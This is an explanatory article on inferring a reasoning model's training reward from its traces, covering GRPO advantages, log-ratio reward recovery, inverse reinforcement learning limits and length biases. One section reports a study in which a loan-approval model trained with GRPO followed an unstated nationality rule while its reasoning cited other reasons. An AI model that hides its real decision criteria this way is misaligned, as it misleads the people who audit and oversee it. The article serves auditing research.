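# Inferring a model's training objective from the statistics of its reasoning traces

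## Reward signals, reasoning traces and the auditor's task

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. In the trace, the model may restate the problem, try an approach, check a result and start again. Developers get models to write useful traces largely through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring rule affects what the traces look like. Traces tend to get shorter if the rule penalizes long responses, and if it scores only the final answer, the model can write whatever helps it reach that answer.

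Developers do not always publish the reward rule, and an outsider may have only the finished model to infer it from. Inferring a training objective from the statistics of reasoning traces means working backwards from measurable features of the traces, such as their length, organisation and frequency of self-correction, to the reward that probably produced them. An auditor here is anyone outside the developer who attempts this, such as a regulator, a customer or an academic.

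### How developers make a reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer takes a network with random parameters and trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses token by token. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has generated itself. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write all three stages as one formula. The stages differ mainly in where the text comes from and how much weight each token gets. Every token has a weight of one in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning,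 the weight depends on the reward and can be negative.

Actual pipelines alternate between imitation and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model DeepSeek-R1 in four stages. The first was imitation of curated long traces, and the second was reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and keeping to one language. The third returned to imitation, using about 800,000 samples that mixed the model's own best responses with material unrelated to reasoning. The last was another round of reinforcement learning, which added rewards for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek trained a sister model, R1-Zero, without imitation, and its traces still came to contain self-checking and changes of approach.

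A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model to imitate text that another model wrote. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen 3 models this way, using roughly a tenth of the computing time that reinforcement learning would have needed for comparable gains. Distillation complicates the auditor's task because the small model can pick up habits that the imitated model learned from its reward, even if nobody ever applied that reward to the small model.

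### Four kinds of reward

A model asked to compute 17 × 6 − 20 might write: "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so 17 × 6 = 102. Then 102 − 20 = 82." The answer is right, but the model had to correct its first step. Another attempt might get each step right the first time: "17 × 6 = 102. Then 102 − 20 = 82."

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so both attempts receive 1. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the result, and this kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

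A process reward scores the individual steps. A grading model might give the repaired attempt 0, 1 and 1, and the clean attempt 1 and 1. Wang and colleagues define the credit for a step as the sum of the scores from that step to the end, so both attempts total 2. A developer who wants to penalize the slip has to give it a negative score or average the scores over the steps, which gives the repaired attempt 2/3 and the clean attempt 1.

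A preference reward comes from a separate model trained on human or AI judgements of which response is better. The standard method converts the difference between two responses' scores into a predicted probability that a judge prefers one to the other. If the repaired attempt scores 1.2 and the clean one 2.0, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the clean one is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%.

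A length penalty is a term that a developer adds to another reward to lower the score of longer responses. If a correct response earns 1 point before the penalty and the penalty is 0.005 points per token, a correct response of 40 tokens earns 0.8 and one of 20 tokens earns 0.9.

The outcome reward gives the two attempts the same score. Step grading can favour the clean one because it contains no error, a preference reward because it reads better, and a length penalty because it is shorter. So a model whose traces rarely contain slips of this kind could have been trained with any of these three signals, or could just have started from a better base model. This overlap is a large part of why the auditor's job is hard.

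### From rewards to advantages

An algorithm has to convert rewards into changes to the model. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 both used GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt the model samples a group of responses, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

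Suppose a model makes four attempts and gets one right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If three of the four are right, each correct response has an advantage of only 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the rewards have no effect on the model.

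A length penalty changes that last case. Suppose all four attempts are correct and use 40, 60, 80 and 100 tokens. With the penalty of 0.005 a token, the rewards are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The group contributed nothing without the penalty, but now it pushes the model strongly towards shorter attempts. A penalty one tenth as large would give the same advantages, because dividing by σ cancels the size of the penalty.

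Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so in the repaired attempt above, the wrong line "17 × 6 = 112" gets as much reinforcement as the line that fixed it. The original form of GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length and penalizes drift from the reference model, the model as it was before this stage of training. Developers vary these details, so two models with the same reward can still receive rather different training updates. OLMo 3, a fully open model, was trained without the drift penalty or the division by σ.

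### The auditor's problem

An auditor has measurements of some traces and a list of candidate rewards: correct answers alone, approved steps, human preference, brevity, or a mixture. For each candidate, the auditor estimates how probable the measurements would be if the developer had trained with it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60% of models trained with a length penalty show some pattern, against 20% of models trained without one. Finding the pattern then triples the odds that there was a penalty. If both figures were 60%, finding it would leave the odds unchanged. A measurable property that is more likely under one reward than under others is called a signature.

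Models are often trained on a mixture of reward signals. DeepSeek-R1's last stage combined rule-based and preference rewards, after an earlier stage that used only rule-based ones. The base model, the details of the algorithm and the examples used for imitation also shape the traces. An auditor is therefore comparing whole training recipes, and to isolate the effect of the reward must know the rest of the recipe or hold it fixed.

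How far this can go depends on access. Roughly from least to most, an auditor might have:

- answers and token counts, which show accuracy and the length of the trace but nothing of its content;
- summarised traces;
- full traces, in which one can count steps and revisions;
- token probabilities, meaning the chance that the model assigned to each token, including tokens it did not choose;
- the reference model, which allows a before-and-after comparison;
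- training checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves along the way, which show when each habit appeared.

These kinds of access do not form a strict hierarchy. Someone who downloads a model's weights can generate full traces and compute probabilities but may lack the reference model.

### What commercial services return

The big American services provide summaries of a model's reasoning but not the raw text. According to OpenAI's documentation, which covered GPT-6.2 in November 2026, the company gives customers a summary if they ask for one and reports the exact number of reasoning tokens. Google did the same for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models in September 2026. Both companies let customers adjust how much reasoning the model does, so a token count means little unless the auditor also knows the setting.

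Anthropic is a little more restrictive. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covered Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in November 2026, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes summaries, which the newer Claude models omit by default. Customers pay for the full trace, so the bill still reflects its length. The newer models also reject non-default sampling settings and prefilled answers (text the customer supplies to start the model's response), which rules out some experiments an auditor might want to run. Requests to write out the reasoning in the answer may be refused. Access used to be wider. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) lists full thinking output for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only summaries for the Claude 4 models.

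Distillation is a major reason for keeping reasoning traces secret. Training a student on a teacher's step-by-step traces transfers far more ability than training it on the answers, and Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) note in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that some model owners therefore see exposed traces as a risk to their intellectual property. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning to some customers for reuse in later requests and discards it if they switch to another model family, which it describes as one of its "safeguards against distillation".

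A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning trace when counting revisions. Zhang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, compressed about 3,218 tokens of reasoning into summaries of 688. When they had a small model summarise DeepSeek-R1's traces, to imitate a service that provides summaries, 6,131 tokens became 432. The summariser also rewords what it keeps, so counting how often the word "wait" appears would mostly measure the summariser's word choice.

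Other services return full traces. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, as of August 2026 the company's service returns the chain of thought for its V4 models, although the temperature setting has no effect in that mode. Google Cloud's Korean-language page *개방형 모델의 사고 모드* ("Thinking mode for open models") shows that full traces are also returned for Z.ai's GLM 5.2. The sample response there contains no token probabilities, but they were not requested. Only a release like OLMo 3's also includes every training stage, checkpoint and data point, and models documented that thoroughly are among those that least need this kind of audit.

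### What a trace is evidence of

A trace is generated text that can help a model reach an answer without being a correct derivation of that answer, let alone a record of the computation inside the network. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give correct answers without correct derivations. They used iGSM, a set of computer-generated school arithmetic problems for which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

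The share of correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every check of syntax and arithmetic, and their faults appeared only when they were compared with the problem. In one problem, for example, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee happens to have 21 salivary glands. A trace that should add a manatee's glands to its other organs could wrongly add the number of manatees instead and still reach the right total.

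The researchers also damaged the training traces on purpose. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems within the training range, but a model trained with no traces solved 88%. After training on traces with the first 30% of sentences scrambled, a model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, against 25% for the model with no traces, even though none of its traces passed the checker. The later sentences stayed intact and may account for much of the benefit.

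These were tiny models that learned by imitation, with no reinforcement learning, and Puduppully and colleagues did not measure whether the traces reflected the internal computation. The 31.6% figure is not an estimate for commercial models, but it is enough to show that a plausible trace can't be assumed to describe how the model works. Statistical inference about the reward does not require an accurate trace, because rewards change the probability of text and that change can be measured either way.

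The more serious problem for an auditor is that other parts of training also change the text. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities a question needs, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained the same kind of model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, the share of traces with no unnecessary computation fell from 99.9% to 40%. The original models had learned to skip unneeded quantities largely from their training examples, but an auditor who saw this behavior in an unfamiliar model could easily have attributed it to a length penalty.

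## What a trained model's probabilities reveal about its reward

Puduppully and colleagues could trace a habit to the training examples because they trained a second model on different ones. An auditor of a finished model can rarely do that. But if the developer has released the weights of both the trained model and the reference model, the auditor can feed the same trace to each and compare the probabilities they assign to it. Habits that both models learned in pretraining or imitation mostly cancel out, which leaves the change that reinforcement learning made. Under an idealised account of that training, the auditor can recover the reward almost completely from this change.

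### From rewards to probabilities and back

In the idealised account, training finds the distribution over traces that has the highest value of

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to a trace y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the traces that the trained model writes. It is zero if the two models are identical. The developer chooses β, and a large β keeps the trained model close to the reference model it started from.

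*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the best distribution. Take one prompt. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one trace to another can't improve the total, so the marginal value of probability must be the same for every trace:

r(y) − β [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] = c

Here r(y) is the reward of trace y, and c is a constant for the prompt. Solving for π(y) gives

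π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each trace's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula round:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

"Direct Preference Optimization" uses this equation to train models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without building a separate reward model. An auditor can use the same equation to compute the reward from the weights of the trained model and the reference model. Calculating the normalizing constant Z would require summing over every possible trace, which is infeasible, but Z is the same for all traces of a prompt and cancels when the auditor compares two of them. The auditor can therefore recover rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.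 If the developer had added five points to the reward of every response to some prompt, the trained model would be exactly the same.

The auditor can compute the log probability of any trace under both models, even if neither wrote it, by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. Adding them up matters because the change at any one token may be tiny. If a right answer earns one point and β is 0.04, the formula multiplies the odds of a right trace over a wrong one by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Over 5,000 tokens, that is an average difference of only 0.005 per token in the log ratio.

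### Three traces, three explanations

Suppose a model can answer 17 × 6 − 20 in just three ways. Two are the clean and repaired attempts from the first section, which take 20 and 40 tokens. The third also takes 40 tokens, but it never corrects the wrong first line and ends at 92. The probabilities are invented:

| Trace | Reference model | Trained model | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
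| Clean, right | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Repaired, right | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Failed, wrong | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 | −1.79 |

The rewards therefore rank in that order, whatever β was. To calculate the gaps between them, the auditor needs β or the size of one gap. The repaired and failed attempts have the same length and contain the same slip, so the auditor might assume that they differ in reward only because one is right, and that a right answer is worth one point. Their log ratios differ by 2.20, which makes β about 0.46. The log ratios of the clean and repaired attempts differ by 0.69, so the clean one earned about 0.32 points more.

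That extra 0.32 has at least three explanations:

- a length penalty of 0.016 points per token, over 20 tokens;
- a preference reward from a model that scores the tidy trace 0.32 higher than either untidy one;
- a process reward that takes off 0.32 points for the wrong first line.

All three fit the table exactly, so neither more copies of these traces nor more precise probabilities would tell them apart. The auditor needs a trace that they would score differently, such as a clean attempt that runs to 40 tokens because it includes long explanations. A length penalty would score it the same as the repaired attempt, while a process reward that only punishes errors would score it the same as the short clean one. With many such traces, the auditor could estimate how much the log ratio depends on length, errors and style.

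A trained model's probabilities can distinguish two rewards as long as the rewards score at least one trace differently. If human judges reliably prefer short responses, a preference model trained on their choices may score every trace exactly as a length penalty would, and then the weights of a model trained on either reward can't show which one the developer used. An auditor could still say that training rewarded brevity, which is what matters for many purposes.

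### Where in the trace the reward fell

The objective above contains only the total reward of each trace, so two reward schemes that give every trace the same total have the same optimum, however they divide the reward among steps. The log ratios of individual steps at that optimum therefore can't distinguish process rewards from outcome rewards.

The log ratios of individual steps can be misleading. Suppose the developer rewarded only right answers, and training changed the three probabilities from 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The right first line begins only the clean attempt, so its probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, a log ratio of 0.69. The wrong first line begins the other two, so its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, a log ratio of −0.29. The model writes the wrong line less often only because that line more often leads to a wrong answer, but the log ratios make it look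 as though someone had graded the first line itself. In the repaired attempt, the correction that follows the wrong line has a log ratio of 0.98, so the total is 0.69, the same as for the clean attempt.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out the general case. At each token, β times the log ratio equals the reward given there plus the change in value. The value of a partial trace is roughly the best total reward, net of the divergence penalty, that the model can still expect from that point. The intermediate values cancel when these terms are summed over the trace, so the auditor can recover the total reward up to a constant. At a single token, though, the auditor can't tell reward from a change in value.

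In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave each situation an arbitrary score, called a potential. They showed that adding the change in potential at every move to the learner's reward doesn't change the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing moves. Apart from rescaling, any other added reward may change the best policy in some environment. A developer could use this result to build a process reward that scores each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success. If the last estimate is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the step rewards add up to the outcome minus the opening estimate. The opening estimate is the same for every trace of the prompt, so the best policy is the same as under a plain outcome reward.

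Most process rewards aren't constructed this way. Averaging the step scores, for example, gives the clean attempt a higher total reward than the repaired one, and that difference shows up in the log ratios. Step rewards also change how a model learns before it reaches an optimum, so in practice they can affect the trained model in ways this theory doesn't cover.

### What inverse reinforcement learning cannot identify

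Working out a reward from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and found that any observed policy is optimal under many different rewards. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all behavior equally good. They suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones. This convention is sensible, but it is not evidence that the chosen reward is the true one.

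How ambiguous the reward remains depends on how strongly the learner favours its best actions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that a policy that always takes a best action reveals which actions are best but very little about how much better they are. If the policy takes better actions more often but still tries the others, it determines the reward up to added potentials and a reshuffling of rewards between the possible results of one action. That reshuffling is impossible in text generation, since adding a token to a text has only one result. A language model that still gives some probability to its second choices is therefore easier to audit. These theorems assume unlimited data and a learner that follows the assumed rule exactly, though Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real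 learners are unlikely to do so.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, for a policy of the second type, one can assign any values to the situations and find a reward that fits. Observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates for later rewards, can remove some of this ambiguity. But a language model's environment is always the same, because each token is added to the end of the text, and Rafailov and colleagues note that discounting is unusual in preference training. We therefore still can't tell where in a trace the reward falls.

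Step rewards should speed up learning, and an auditor could look for this in checkpoints, but fast learning alone is weak evidence of step rewards. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based rewards can have exactly the same effect, update by update, as starting with better estimates of each action's value. The proof covers learners that store these estimates. GRPO doesn't, so an auditor may learn more from the checkpoints of a language model.

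Rafailov and colleagues also showed that every language model is optimal for some reward on its tokens. The log-ratio formula will therefore return a reward for any pair of models, even if the second learned purely by imitation. An auditor can't tell from the calculation alone whether such a reward was used in training.

### When training departs from the formula

The exponential formula doesn't describe GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where GRPO stops changing a model, ignoring the clipping that limits each update. The result is

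π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where a(y) is the trace's expected advantage, measured from the average over the trained model's own traces. The formula differs because GRPO's penalty in effect averages over the reference model's traces and not the trained model's. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a solution of the same shape for a divergence measured in that direction.

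For the table above, this formula gives a(y)/β of 0.67 for the clean attempt, 0.33 for the repaired one and −5 for the failed one. With large groups, gaps in advantage are proportional to gaps in reward. If a right answer is again worth one point, the clean attempt earned only 0.06 points more than the repaired one. An auditor who assumed the wrong algorithm would therefore have estimated the length penalty at about five times its size. Both formulas put the traces in the same order, so the ranking is a safer finding than the size of the gaps.

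With groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which response scored higher. Vojnovic and Yun calculate that for a question with two possible answers and large groups, the better answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), provided the reference model gave it a nonzero probability. When β is 0.04, which they cite as the default in Hugging Face's training library, this minimum is 99.8%. They also show that correcting the penalty and no longer dividing by the standard deviation would bring back rewards and probabilities like those in the exponential formula.

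Some developers, including the makers of OLMo 3, leave out the divergence penalty. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that without the penalty, common algorithms with right-or-wrong rewards optimize some increasing function of the probability of a right answer. The reference model doesn't appear in that objective. Any split of probability between the clean and repaired attempts is optimal as long as the failed attempt has zero probability, so the objective alone can't explain why a finished model has a particular split.

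*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards the solution closest to the original model, even without a penalty for moving away from it. In the example, the closest distribution that is always right gives the clean and repaired attempts 0.5 each, which preserves their original odds. If that tendency were exact, a shift in those odds would be good evidence of an extra reward.

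A trained model's probabilities are probably not an exact enough guide to its reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes models to concentrate on a few outcomes, and that a divergence penalty only resists the push. This can happen because training reinforces a trace only when the model samples it. If one of two correct traces is sampled slightly more often by luck, it gets more reinforcement and is then sampled more often still. A log-ratio gap of 0.69 between them could therefore come from luck alone. Comparing several training runs with different random seeds would reveal this, but an auditor usually has only one finished model.

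Even a published β may not measure how strongly training pulled a model towards its reference model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, some runs had a reference term in the loss with β at 0.01. The software treated the reference probabilities as constants, so changing them would not have changed the update. The paper therefore doesn't interpret its β as a pull towards the reference model. An auditor who took 0.01 from a list of settings and used it in the formula would infer a meaningless reward.

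Stopping training early causes a different problem. If an algorithm with step size η multiplies each trace's probability by exp(ηr) at every step and rescales the total to 1, then T steps without any penalty give the exponential formula with 1/β replaced by ηT. A short run is then indistinguishable from a long run with a strong penalty, although the ranking of traces is still right. Actual training, however, samples only a small share of the possible traces, and each update changes parameters that all traces share. The log ratio of a trace that never came up in training may therefore depend more on how the network generalises than on the reward.

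### Recovering a toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could recover a reward they had chosen. They trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. To recover the reward, they added one trainable layer to a frozen language model and adjusted that layer until non-toxic sentences scored well above toxic ones. This method follows Ng and Russell's idea of separating good behavior from bad as widely as possible, and doesn't use log ratios.

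The abstract gives an accuracy of up to 85% in predicting human preferences, but the results section gives 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one in telling toxic from non-toxic sentences. Accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the toxicity training had gone badly and the example sentences were a mixture.

These numbers don't show that an auditor could discover an unknown reward. The researchers trained the recovery layer on 1,500 sentences, half toxic and half not, and specified which half should score higher. This is close to training a toxicity classifier, and would probably produce one whatever the language model's reward had been. That could explain why the recovered reward was more accurate for the larger model, even though toxicity training had barely changed that model. Training cut the smaller model's chance of producing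 toxic text from 12.38% to 6.71%, but the larger model's only from 23.65% to 22.16%. A useful control would have been to test whether the procedure still returned a toxicity reward for a model trained for something unrelated, such as politeness.

In a smaller demonstration, the researchers had a model complete sentences with pleasant or insulting adjectives and varied the number of toxic examples. The recovered reward had a precision of roughly 0.75 with the full set and 0.64 with no toxic examples. The test without toxic examples is closer to an auditor's position, though someone still had to choose sentences in which toxicity was what varied. For a closed model, Joselowitz and colleagues recommend prompts that capture the property of interest, so the auditor must already suspect what that property is.

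The experiment also illustrates the ambiguity that the theory predicts. The researchers saved a reward model after each of 60 training passes. They show eight that classify about equally well but score sentences differently, some mainly penalizing toxicity and others mainly rewarding its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But it leaves an auditor uncertain about what the original developer did.

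### A loan officer with an unstated rule

The toxicity models wrote no reasoning traces. In another experiment with a known reward, *Do models say what they learn?* tested whether a model's traces would mention the rule it was rewarded for following. The researchers wrote descriptions of fictional loan applicants, giving each one's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses, and labelled every Canadian "approve" and every American "reject". They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A recommendation that matched the label earned up to 2 points, and correct formatting and a valid answer earned up to 0.5 each. No part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

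The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it for about 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. Its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor and gave other reasons instead. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it described the same $1,090 shortfall as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, against 42.8% before training, usually where the model was repeating the application.

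The traces reflected the rule without stating it. The researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so the decision depended mostly on the slant of the reasoning, which nationality had determined.

To an auditor who read them one at a time, these traces would look like a cautious loan officer's reasoning. Log ratios would probably have exposed the rule, because training should have raised the probability of approval for Canadians and lowered it for Americans, however the model justified its decisions. The auditor would still have to think of sorting the applicants by nationality. An auditor who thought of that and had access to the model's decisions could find the bias without any reasoning traces, by switching applicants'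 nationalities and counting approvals.

The experiment is limited because it used only one model, whose earlier chat training may discourage it from citing nationality. The rule was also simple enough to apply without any reasoning, and a model may be less able to leave a rule unstated when applying it takes several steps. When the researchers tried other rules, they found it hard to define when a trace "uses" an attribute, and they left that judgement to a small OpenAI model.

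With those other rules, such as approving by age, occupation or income, the model tended to cite an attribute as a reason more often after training if citing it had correlated with right decisions before, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. Most of the changes were modest, even though the decisions had come to depend almost entirely on the attribute.

This fits a broader hypothesis that useless patterns survive in reasoning traces because they once accompanied reward. GRPO reinforces everything in a successful trace, including the parts that didn't help. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a stock phrase appears in 60% of its right attempts and 40% of its wrong ones without affecting any of them. In 100 attempts, training reinforces the phrase 30 times and discourages it 20 times, with equal strength, so the phrase becomes more common. Once the model is always right,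 every advantage is zero, and training doesn't remove the phrase unless the developer penalises length. The loan model's reasoning may have survived this way, since the model still mostly made the right decisions in a later test where it had to answer without writing any reasoning.

A pattern can therefore become more common without being rewarded. If the model in the example became right every time but otherwise behaved as before, the share of traces with the phrase would rise from 50% to 60%. An auditor counting phrases would see a change of style and might suspect a preference reward. But each right trace would have doubled in probability, with or without the phrase, and the equal log ratios would show that the phrase itself was not rewarded.

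## Trace length under rewards for correct answers

Length is the easiest property of a trace to measure. Customers can often count the tokens even when a company hides its model's reasoning. But a trace's length, like the stock phrase in the last example, can change a great deal even when the reward has no term for it. Length alone therefore doesn't show whether training rewarded only correct answers or also penalized long traces.

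Rewarding correct answers can change trace length, most simply because length and correctness are often correlated. The reward makes traces longer if long attempts succeed more often than short ones, and shorter if they succeed less often.

A token limit can also shorten traces. Developers cap the length of responses during training, and an attempt that hits the cap before giving an answer gets no reward, however good its reasoning. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, using GRPO, a reward for right answers and a cap of 8,192 tokens. They tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Before training, the model scored 55.3% with a limit of 32,768 tokens but only 39.3% with a limit of 8,192. Afterwards it scored 54.4% and 51.7% respectively. The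 model had become no better at solving the problems, but it had learned to finish within the shorter limit. An auditor could easily mistake this shortening for the effect of a length penalty.

### How GRPO's loss favours some lengths

The other common reason is the division by response length in GRPO's original loss. Leaving out the drift penalty and the clipping, training tries to increase

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ Aᵢ ρᵢₜ

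G is the number of responses in the group, |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the model sampled it, so the ratio starts at 1.

Take a group of four responses, two right and two wrong. The right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1:

| Response | Tokens | Weight of each token |
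|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | 400 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, long | 400 | −0.0025 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.01 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified a length bias in training. Training reinforces correct answers more strongly when they are short and penalizes wrong answers less when they are long.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that this explanation covers only the denominator. A longer response also has more tokens to add up, so 400 tokens at 0.0025 have the same total weight as 100 tokens at 0.01. This is correct for the value of the loss. But a response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and training weights that sum by 0.01 for the short correct answer and 0.0025 for the long one. For a small update, this is equivalent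 to leaving the loss undivided and using the advantage divided by the length as the reward. So the bias is real, and Fatemi and colleagues find a bias in the same direction in their own analysis of GRPO.

The bias doesn't necessarily change average length. In the table, the weights of the two short responses cancel, and so do those of the two long ones. GRPO's advantages always add up to zero within a group, so if right and wrong attempts have the same range of lengths, dividing by length favours shorter right responses and longer wrong ones, with no overall push either way. Whether an attempt will fail isn't known in advance, but a trace that is going badly often contains clues, such as a contradiction or an implausible number. The model can presumably learn to stop soon when the trace is going well and to continue when it isn't.

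### Taking the division out

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by each response's length. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never got right.

One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under both algorithms, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, incorrect responses were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining was also less verbose under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO.

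Some of the growth therefore remains after the correction, probably because longer attempts were succeeding more often. DeepSeek had reported that R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the loss formula may have contributed to this growth. It is hard to say how much, because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once and their main comparison doesn't separate them.

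*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) links the growth in length to incorrect responses in particular. The researchers trained the same small model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct responses became slightly longer, while incorrect ones first shortened and then lengthened substantially. When the model was trained only on its own correct responses, correct and incorrect responses stayed about equally long.

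Part of this difference may come from problem difficulty. As a model improves, a larger share of the problems it still fails are hard, and hard problems tend to produce longer traces. The GRPO model reached 71% accuracy and the model trained only on right answers reached 54%, so the problems they still failed weren't equally hard. Samineni and colleagues attribute the difference to the division by length, but their experiment removed the wrong answers from training and kept the division.

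An auditor can't tell from the algorithm's name whether the loss was divided by response length. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm, doesn't include this division as published, but in 2025 Liu and colleagues found it in all five popular open-source implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every block of text has the same length and the division does no harm. Conversely, OLMo 3 was trained with a version of GRPO that omits the division.

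### Why PPO can lengthen failed attempts

PPO treats length differently because it doesn't give every token the same advantage. It trains a second network to estimate, at each token, the reward the response will eventually receive. A token's advantage depends on how far later events differ from those estimates, and a setting called λ (lambda) determines how quickly the influence of later events fades. Fatemi and colleagues analysed the usual case, in which the only reward comes at the end.

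Let R be the final reward minus the network's last estimate, and suppose that the estimates barely change before then. The last token has an advantage of R, the one before it λR, the one before that λ²R, and so on. If λ is 0.95, a common choice, the advantages of a long response add up to about R/(1 − 0.95), or 20R. PPO implementations then divide by the number of tokens T, which gives an average of about

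R / (T(1 − λ))

For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the average advantage per token is about −0.1 over 100 tokens and −0.025 over 400, so the longer response is penalized less per token. For a correct answer with R = +1, the averages are 0.2 and 0.05, so the shorter response is rewarded more per token. If λ is 1, every token has an advantage of R and the average no longer depends on length. But errors in the network's estimates then add up over the whole response, which can make training slow or unstable.

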